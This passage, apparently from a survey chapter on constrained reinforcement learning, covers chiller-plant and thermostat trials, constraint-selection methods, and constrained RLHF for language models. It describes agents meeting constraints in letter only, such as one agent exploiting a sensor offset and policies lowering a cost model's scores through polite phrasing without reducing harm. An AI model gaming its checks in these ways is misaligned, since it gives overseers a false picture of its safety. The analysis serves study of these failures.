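The researchers found excessively tight limits in two ways. Sometimes both controllers broke the same limit, which suggested that nobody had really been enforcing it. At other times, the existing controller took an action that the constraints prohibited for BCOOLER, and the predictions showed that BCOOLER would have chosen it too if allowed. The researchers and Trane then relaxed the constraint.

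Comparing a new constraint with existing practice is a good test, and it takes little work because the records already exist. If the agent would choose a forbidden action, that is evidence that the action saves energy, not that it is safe. A record of the old controller taking that action for years without complaint is better evidence of safety, but only if someone would have noticed any harm. An engineer who knows why a limit was set should therefore still decide whether to relax it.

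### Limits that the model could not check

One constraint allowed a chiller to switch on or off at most once every two hours. Switching one off therefore required predicting whether the others could meet demand for the next two hours, but the networks of the agent, BCOOLER, predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The engineers wrote separate rules for how many chillers to run, based on their knowledge and past data, and left the other settings to BCOOLER.

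A less visible problem came from the training data. The existing controller followed fixed rules, so many settings never changed in its records. Networks trained on these records could predict the measurements quite well without using the settings. Such a network can't filter the 100,000 combinations, because it makes the same prediction for all of them, so they all pass or all fail.

The usual measure of prediction error did not reveal this, but the researchers found it by testing cases where they knew the answer. For example, running two chillers under low demand uses more energy than running one, so the prediction should change when the number of chillers does. They gave each prediction a smaller set of inputs, chosen with the help of domain experts. Later they trained the networks only on data from BCOOLER's own control, although they had about ten times as much from the old controller.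 The constraint checks therefore relied on data from the agent's exploration. If a facility allows no exploration, its filter may be unable to separate safe settings from unsafe ones.

Luo and colleagues could not measure how much each of these repairs helped. Weather and demand varied too much, and the trials were too short to run versions of the agent side by side.

### Later field trials

*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long test in which a learning agent adjusted a heat pump's thermostat in an occupied house in Indiana. By the paper's count, earlier peer-reviewed tests of reinforcement learning in homes totaled only 43 days. For comparison, a planning controller that engineers had set up by hand ran the same house for another month.

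The agent used 20.9% less energy than a constant thermostat setting would have, and the planning controller used 18.1% less. The 95% confidence intervals were 2.6% to 38.3% and 4.4% to 30.9%, so the trial doesn't show that either controller saves more than the other. The planning controller kept the house acceptably warm, but the agent kept it cooler. The occupants reported discomfort three times under the agent, once soon after the start and twice around the middle of the month.

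The agent's objective weighed deviations from the desired temperature against energy use, so it could trade some comfort for energy savings. Mulayim and colleagues had no detailed simulator for training the agent, and they list safe initial behaviour as one of the remaining difficulties. They estimate that the agent would take about six days to set up in another house, compared with nine for the planning controller. The shorter setup is an advantage, but people have to live in the house while the agent adapts.

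*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites a 2025 trial by Zhan and colleagues in a working data centre, where an agent trained on past records reduced energy use by 14% to 21%. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) lists energy cost reductions of up to 45%, with temperatures within 1.2°C of the target. It warns that the studies it covers used different baselines, measures and test conditions, so their savings are not directly comparable. An expert would also want to know whether a 1.2°C deviation is acceptable in a given building.

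### Letting several restrictions compete

Experts often know roughly what a good policy looks like but aren't sure how to express it as a rule. For example, designers of film recommendation systems have reason to think variety keeps users interested. They could require three different genres among the last five films, or two among the last ten, and the wrong choice could make the recommendations worse.

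Mu, Theocharous and colleagues (2021), in *Constraint Sampling Reinforcement Learning*, let the expert supply several versions and find out by trial which one works best. Each version is a restriction, which works like an action mask but is meant to speed up learning by excluding actions that are probably bad. Their algorithm, CSRL, works as follows:

1. Create one learner for each restriction. The expert can include a learner with no restriction.
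2. Before each run, give every learner a score equal to its average return so far plus a bonus that is larger for learners with fewer runs. The learner with the highest score controls the run.
3. Share the data from the run with all learners that can use it.
4. Drop the learner that has just controlled the run if its value estimates have stopped changing, another learner has a higher average return, and a learner with a looser version of its restriction remains.

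The algorithm needs step 4 because the bonus makes it slow to abandon a poor restriction. In the experiments, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the bonus was √(log t)/√n, where t is the number of runs so far and n is the number the learner has controlled. Without step 4, if two learners had steady average returns of 0.6 and 0.5, the worse one would control about 190 of the first 1,000 runs.

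The condition about a looser restriction protects against mistakes. A learner may seem to have finished when it hasn't, or have a low average because of bad luck. If the algorithm wrongly drops that learner, the looser learner can still learn any policy the dropped one could have learned. But the condition also prevents the algorithm from ever dropping a poor restriction if the expert hasn't supplied a looser version of it.

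Mu and colleagues tested CSRL in four simulated domains. In the film domain, the restrictions required different amounts of variety. In education, the agent chose among 51 algebra problems, and each restriction was a different map of which problems students should master before others. In HIV treatment, each restriction limited the agent to treatments that had worked best for other groups of patients. In the lunar lander game, the agent could choose only actions that one or more earlier pilots would have taken. The table shows how many runs each method needed to reach 90% of the highest average return observed.

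| Domain | CSRL | Earlier method that never drops a learner | No restriction | Best restriction, if known beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 790 | 2,410 | About 16,000 | 360 |
| Film recommendation | 1,408 | 1,402 | 2,160 | 0 |
| HIV treatment | 288 | 7,875 | 1,600 | 0 |
| Lunar lander | 580 | 3,011 | 1,600 | 201 |

CSRL was 1.5 to 20 times as fast as learning without a restriction. The gain was largest in education, which had by far the most actions to choose from. The earlier method was slower than unrestricted learning in two domains, so a list of candidate restrictions can slow learning if the algorithm cannot quickly discard the bad ones. In film recommendation, dropping learners made no difference at this level of performance.

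The education domain also showed the risk of relying on a single restriction from the expert, which may be too tight. An agent that followed only the tightest map of prerequisites quickly settled on a return far below the best. Its learning curve alone would look like success, because it rises fast and then stays level, so the loss is visible only in comparison with a less restricted agent.

In another version of the HIV simulator, every restriction excluded the best policy. CSRL soon dropped the restrictions and came close to the results of unrestricted learning, while the earlier method took longer. CSRL could do this only because its candidates included the option of no restriction. In another test, CSRL learned faster from five restrictions that included the best one than from the full set of 13, but it did worse when the five left the best one out.

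Mu and colleagues prove that, in the long run, at least one learner whose restriction permits the best policy will control more runs than any learner whose restriction excludes it. "Best" here means the best policy that any learner eventually finds. The proof assumes that every learner converges, and that all learners whose restrictions permit this policy reach its return. It puts no limit on how bad the runs can be before then.

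CSRL evaluates a restriction only by return, so it will drop a safety rule that lowers the return. This makes it suitable for an expert's advice but not for minimum requirements. An expert who has both kinds of rule could apply the safety rules to every learner and vary only the advice between learners. In the HIV example, no learner could then prescribe a dangerous combination of drugs, but the algorithm could still reject the assumption that the new patients resemble an earlier group.

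### When a restriction keeps the best policy

A restriction doesn't lower the best achievable return if at least one best policy uses only allowed actions. This is hard to check before learning, because the best policy isn't known yet. *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (Chen, 2023) gives a test that doesn't require knowing the best policy. It applies to rules about sequences of actions. For example, a supervisor program forbids a robot with a faulty motor from turning right twice in a row, because doing so might make a breakdown more likely.

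As in the warehouse problem, Q-learning relies on the agent trying every action in every state again and again, which is impossible if a rule always forbids an action in some state. The robot's rule forbids the action only after certain histories, so the agent may still be able to try it by reaching the same state another way. Chen proves that the agent can still try everything if and only if the rule meets this condition:

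for every state s other than the goal, and every action a, some permitted sequence of actions leads to s and permits a next

Two rules on a four-by-four grid show the difference. The agent starts at the top left and has to reach the bottom right. The first rule forbids two moves to the right in a row. If the agent reaches the second square of the top row by moving right, it can't move right again, but it may do so if it got there by moving down, right and up. The same is true of the other squares, so the rule passes the test.

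The second rule lets the agent move right only immediately after moving down. No move down ends in the top row, so the agent can never move right there. The rule fails the test, and the agent's estimates for those moves will remain guesses.

But a rule can fail Chen's test and still allow the best policy. If every move carries the same penalty, the best route is the shortest, which takes six moves. The agent can follow the second rule and still finish in six by alternating between down and right. To pass the test, a rule must let the agent learn the value of everything, which is more than the agent needs to find one best route, so an expert shouldn't discard a useful rule just because it fails the test.

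Passing the test means only that the agent can learn the best policy for the unconstrained problem, and that policy may break the rule. On the grid, moving right three times and then down three times is also a shortest route, although the first rule forbids it. This doesn't matter if the robot's motor will be repaired after training, but if the rule is permanent, the supervisor has to stay on and the expert needs to know the best return among policies that comply.

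The supervisor needs no knowledge of the environment, but the test requires a known environment in which every action has a predictable result. The test therefore suits a teacher who plans a student's exercises in a simulator better than it suits a chiller plant. Chen also notes that a rule can leave the agent with no permitted action before it reaches the goal. The run then ends early, even though the agent has followed the rule.

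### Meeting a requirement in letter only

An agent can also comply with a constraint while defeating its purpose. This often happens when the constraint uses a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for what the expert cares about. Suppose an agent must keep a data centre's average temperature below 27°C. If nine racks of computers are at 22°C and one is at 42°C, the average is 24°C, so the agent complies while one rack overheats. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes a method that fixes this by measuring compliance at the rack level instead of assuming a uniform temperature.

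Averages can also make a controller look more compliant than it is. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025) compares a learning agent with a rule-based controller for chillers at an Australian university. The agent ran the chillers at 83% of capacity on average, compared with 81% for the rule-based controller, and used less energy. But it let the load fall below the lower limit more often. The paper nevertheless concludes that the agent adhered better to the constraints.

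The paper points out that these violations were short and happened when the campus needed little cooling, and it leaves the problem to later research. An expert who set the limit to protect the chillers would want to see how often, how far and for how long the agent fell below it. The limit may also need an exception for times of very low demand, but that is for the expert to decide.

When a sensor is faulty, an agent can satisfy a constraint as written without serving its purpose, even if the expert has chosen the right quantity to constrain. In the chiller-plant trials, the supply water had to stay at or below 45°F, as measured by one main sensor. A sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the main one, although both measured nearly the same water. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the main sensor's reading to exactly 45°F.

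Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement because the agent corrected for a miscalibrated sensor and saved energy. They are right if the main sensor was accurate. If it was reading 2°F too low, the water was at 47°F and the agent was breaking the limit while appearing to meet it. Training can't show which sensor is right, because the constraint refers only to the main one. Operators can find out by comparing the sensors when only one chiller is running, since they should then agree, and then testing both against a reliable thermometer.

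The researchers also found sensors that were stuck on one value or used different units from the constraints. Either fault can make a constraint meaningless. If a limit of 45 is in Fahrenheit and the sensor reports Celsius, water at 20°C passes even though it is at 68°F. The researchers turned the faults from the first site into a checklist, which made preparations at the second site much quicker. Automatic checks caught many of the faults that appeared later, but some were found only because people were watching BCOOLER closely or the plant had switched it off.

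*From Data to Valves* (2026) describes a learning controller for cooling valves. Its forecaster, tested on 18 months of measurements, has a proven limit on how much any single corrupt reading can affect it. This should help with an occasional absurd value, but it offers less protection against a drifting sensor, which makes thousands of readings wrong in the same direction.

The hardest case is a harm that nobody listed. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) observes that an agent can satisfy all its safety constraints and still exploit a reward that fails to capture what people want. BCOOLER, for instance, often ran the cooling towers harder so that the chillers could use less power. In a block of flats, louder fans could keep residents awake at night, and an agent rewarded only for saving energy would have no reason to avoid this unless someone had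 set a noise limit.

The paper's remedy is to give less weight to rewards that are uncertain and possibly misleading, and it suggests combining this with constraints. That could help where the program has some sign that the reward is unreliable, but it can't help with the fans if the program has no information about noise and assigns little uncertainty to the energy savings. In that case, the residents would have to complain, and the operators would need a way to turn the complaint into a new constraint before the agent ran another night.

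## Minimum requirements in the training of language models

Listing every unacceptable sentence in advance is even harder than listing every limit in a cooling plant. Developers of language models therefore usually train a second model to score the first model's text, and set the constraint on those scores.

In reinforcement learning for a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of one). A complete answer is a run, and the reward usually arrives only after the last token. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a reward model, a neural network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. If two answers score r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)), which is about 73% when the first scores one point higher. Training also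 penalises the policy for diverging from a reference model, usually the one it started from.

### A price on harm

Training with a single reward requires annotators to weigh helpfulness against harm. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked annotators to judge the two separately. Annotators first marked whether each answer posed a risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence or self-harm. They then ranked answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Annotators agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall ranking.

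Dai and colleagues used these judgements to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. The cost model learns from the rankings which of two answers is more harmful, and from the risk labels where to put zero. Harmful answers should score above zero and harmless ones below.

The original aim was a cost of at most zero for every answer. Reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee that, so Dai and colleagues relaxed it to an average:

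maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ −d

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, R the reward, C the cost and d a safety margin. They solved this with a Lagrangian method. The policy maximises (R − λC)/(1 + λ), and the price λ changes by the rule

ln λ ← ln λ + αλ (average cost + d)

When λ is 1, α is 0.04 and the average cost is 2 points above the limit, one update raises λ by about 8%.

The experiment started from Alpaca-7B, a small model that gave harmful answers to about half the test prompts, and went through three rounds. In each round, researchers collected new answers and labels, trained new reward and cost models, and trained the policy further. The cost limit was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the model and added the prompts that provoked harmful answers.

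The share of answers that annotators labeled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also compared the models in pairs, and the final model gained 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness on the Elo scale used in chess. Many of the test prompts were designed to provoke harm, so neither percentage estimates how often the models would give harmful answers in ordinary use.

The new prompts and labels account for some of this improvement. To isolate the effect of adjusting the weight on harm during training, Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100, and none balanced the two goals as well. The best were 1 and 2, and a finer search might have narrowed the gap.

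Later work often keeps the average limit but enforces it differently. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead of an adjusted one. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off while the model generates text, without changing the model itself.

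### Safe answers that pay for harmful ones

When a limit applies to the average harm of a model's answers, harmless answers can make up for harmful ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*.

RePO counts only costs above zero, so harmless answers can't offset harmful ones. It trains on harmless answers for helpfulness alone and adds a penalty for harmful ones. The penalty's weight can rise to a fixed maximum but never falls.

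| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Answers within the limit, by the cost model | Safe answers, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44% | 24% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 91% | 51% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96% | 72% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 42% | 22% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 77% | 46% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91% | 69% |

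The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF was well within its average limit, yet 23% of its individual answers broke the limit. RePO reduced this to 9%. GPT-4 judged answers to a different set of prompts, so the last two columns are not directly comparable.

A mask or a safety layer would be stricter, but both are hard to apply to text. Whether a sentence is harmful depends on its meaning, so a list of forbidden tokens would miss most harm. Peng and colleagues point out that replacing an answer with the nearest acceptable one would require searching an enormous number of possible texts. Training with a cost model makes harmful answers rarer but not impossible. Dai and colleagues recommend additional checks before and after the model answers.

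As with other penalties, the policy still writes harmful answers during training and is penalized for them only afterwards. Often only a program processes these answers, but in Safe RLHF annotators read many of them, and the project held regular meetings to help them with the stress. An agent that can send messages or delete files could do direct damage by taking a bad action during training.

### Limiting the whole range of costs

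*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares all of a model's costs with those of the reference model. Its method, RAD, in effect sorts a sample of costs from each model and compares the two lists position by position. The new model's costs must be at least 10 points lower on average, with positions where they are higher counted as zero.

Counting an increase in harm as zero improvement weakens the constraint. Suppose four answers from the reference model have harm scores of −3, −1, 1 and 3, where higher is more harmful, and four from the new model score −25, −20, −10 and 6. The improvements are 22, 19, 11 and 0, an average of 13, so the new model passes even though its worst answer is more harmful. Chittepu and colleagues say such reversals typically shrink towards zero as training converges. They also offer versions that give more weight to the most harmful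 answers. A version that counted only the worst quarter would reject the new model in this example.

Seven versions were trained from a model with 3 billion parameters. The cost model classified 55% of the starting model's answers as safe, compared with 93% after Safe RLHF and between 88% and 97% after RAD. The RAD version that counts only the most harmful answers reached 97% but was less helpful than the Safe RLHF model. Another RAD version, whose weights rise exponentially towards the worst answers, reached 96% and was about as helpful as the Safe RLHF model.

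They then tested the models on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The exponential version was less harmful than Safe RLHF on 28% of prompts, more harmful on 20%, and tied on the rest. This advantage is modest and comes from only three repetitions.

### A test that can reject the model

Neither Safe RLHF nor RAD establishes how confident a developer can be that the finished model meets its limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* adds a Seldonian test for this purpose. Its method, HC-RLHF, works as follows:

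1. Set aside some of the prompts for the test.
2. Train a candidate on the others under a pessimistic limit, which adds a multiple of the costs' standard deviation to their average. The multiple is larger than the test requires, because repeated training on the same prompts can make a candidate look safer than it is.
3. Let the candidate answer the prompts set aside, and compute a pessimistic estimate of its average cost: average + t · s/√n. Here s is the standard deviation, n is the number of prompts and t depends on the permitted probability of error, δ.
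4. Return the candidate if this estimate is within the limit. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

Suppose the limit is 0, δ is 10%, the average cost is −0.2 and the standard deviation is 5. The pessimistic estimate is about −0.1 with 4,000 prompts, so the model passes, but about 0.12 with 400 prompts, so it fails despite having the same average cost.

The algorithm returns a model that exceeds the limit with probability at most δ. Returning "No Solution Found" counts as safe in the proof, but a developer who gets that result still has to decide what to use instead. Going back to the starting model doesn't solve the problem if that model was harmful enough to need the training.

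In 30 trials with δ at 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a model that exceeded the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, this would happen only about 4% of the time. But every candidate passed the test, so these trials don't show whether the test would reject a bad one. In another experiment, with a single trial at each limit, HC-RLHF met all five limits from 0 to −12, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

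The extra caution did not make the model less helpful. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's answers more helpful than Safe RLHF's in 55 cases and less helpful in 30. It rated them less harmful in 46 cases and more harmful in 29.

### A score can be too high

A reward model only imperfectly represents people's judgement. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) studied what happens when a policy is optimized too far against a reward model. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a fixed "gold-standard" model in place of people. Past a certain point, the policy's score from the gold-standard model fell as its score from the ordinary reward model rose.

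In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue everyday conversations. They used two scores as rewards. One measured how closely the model's wording matched a real reply, and the other measured whether its reply had the same purpose, such as asking or informing. They measured true quality with an average of other measures of language and variety. When they trained on either score alone, quality rose and then fell. They call the score at which quality peaked the proxy point and use it as a constraint.

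They tried three kinds of constraint:

| Requirement for each score | Main objective | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At least its proxy point | Stay close to the original model | Better than ordinary training, but one score kept rising past its proxy point |
| At most its proxy point | Maximise the weighted scores | Less stable, and worse than the other two |
| Exactly its proxy point | Stay close to the original model | Slightly the best at the end |

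A minimum alone does not stop a score from going too high. In the third version, the weight on a score can become negative, so the agent is rewarded for lowering a score that has passed its proxy point.

Quality improved faster at first but levelled off sooner when the thresholds were 10% too low. When they were 10% too high, the policy pushed the scores beyond their useful range. The two scores also influence each other, and proxy points estimated jointly worked better than those estimated separately.

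Finding the thresholds took ten training runs, though another version of the method adjusted them within a single run of twice the usual length. Both need some access to true quality, which for a real chatbot means asking people. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies the method to a learned reward model, but it also uses a gold-standard model to locate the proxy point.

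### Floors on correctness and safe driving

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of a minimum on task quality. It builds on GRPO, a common training method that samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each with the group's average. Its constraints are limits on rates, such as a minimum share of correct answers.

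GRPO divides scores by their standard deviation within the group, which can distort the weight on a constraint. Suppose a group's length scores have a standard deviation of 10 and its correctness scores 0.5, with equal weights. If the program adds the scores before dividing, length has 20 times as much influence as correctness. Girgis and colleagues divide each score by its own standard deviation before adding, so that its weight determines its influence.

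Training with minimum requirements was tested on school mathematics problems. The main objective was to shorten the answers, with minimum levels set for correctness and for compliance with two formatting rules. The table shows results for models with 7 billion parameters.

| Method | Correct answers | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained GRPO, dividing before adding | 88.7% | 257 |
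| Constrained GRPO, adding before dividing | 73.1% | 120 |
| GDPO, an earlier method without these floors | 76.8% | 127 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 89.1% | 328 |

The two methods with the shortest answers lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. PPO-Lagrangian was about as accurate as the best GRPO version, but it produced longer answers and needs an additional network to estimate values.

The same approach fell short of its minimum requirements in a simulated driving test. A model that reads images and text had to avoid at-fault collisions, stay on the drivable area and drive in the correct direction, each in at least 99% of cases. The rates were 95.7%, 92.8% and 98.9% on real scenes, and 85.3%, 83.0% and 89.7% on harder, synthetic scenes. The model's overall score on the real scenes was still the highest of the trained models, at 0.774, compared with 0.651 before reinforcement learning.

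The reward that looked strictest, which fell to zero after any serious violation, scored 0.612 and produced less compliance than a separate penalty for breaking each rule. Girgis and colleagues attribute this to a lack of useful feedback, because the reward is zero whether the model breaks one rule or all of them. An expert who set 99% as a strict minimum would have to reject all these models.

Budgets for each run raise a similar difficulty. *The Weakest Link* (2026), which trains a model to reason like a stronger "teacher", considers a limit on the total cost of each answer, with a large penalty once the budget runs out. Every token adds to the cost, so the limit discourages long reasoning. At 0.1 per token, a budget of 50 permits 500 tokens, and an answer of 1,000 tokens fails even if no part of it is worse than a shorter answer. The penalty also doesn't indicate which token caused the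 failure.

Agents that use websites work under several limits at once. *Web Agent Agentic Reinforcement Learning Decision Model Under Multi-Cost and Failure Risk* (2026) combines request limits, waiting time and penalties for failure. It notes that most earlier constrained methods limit only one quantity over short tasks. Safe RLHF, for instance, covers only conversations with a single question and answer.

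### If the scoring model is wrong

For school mathematics, a program can compare an answer with the known solution, so a minimum correctness requirement roughly enforces actual correctness. A cost model is much less reliable. The one Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds classified 86% of answers correctly as safe or harmful, and identified the more harmful of two answers 70% of the time. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the unified cost model released with Safe RLHF in 2023, so that model's errors can carry over into new experiments.

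Training can also make such errors more common. Suppose the cost model gives harmful answers a score of −5 instead of 5 when they have a polite, cautious tone. If the policy rewrites 30% of its answers in that style, its average cost falls by 3 points while the harm stays the same. The penalty for harm then falls because the policy appears to be within its limit, which allows more harmful answers of other kinds. The opposite error, such as a high cost score for ordinary medical advice, leads the policy to refuse questions it should answer.

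HC-RLHF's safety test can't detect errors in the cost model, because it uses the same cost model as training. Adding test prompts only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong average. The guarantee also assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts, so it can weaken if people learn to phrase harmful requests differently.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends judging the final system with fresh human ratings and adversarial prompts, even if its reward-model score is high. People could also carry out the last step of HC-RLHF. If they read 300 answers to randomly chosen prompts and find none harmful, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of answers to such prompts are harmful by those readers' standards. An expert can also set a limit on the share of harmful answers more easily than a limit of −3 on a learned score.
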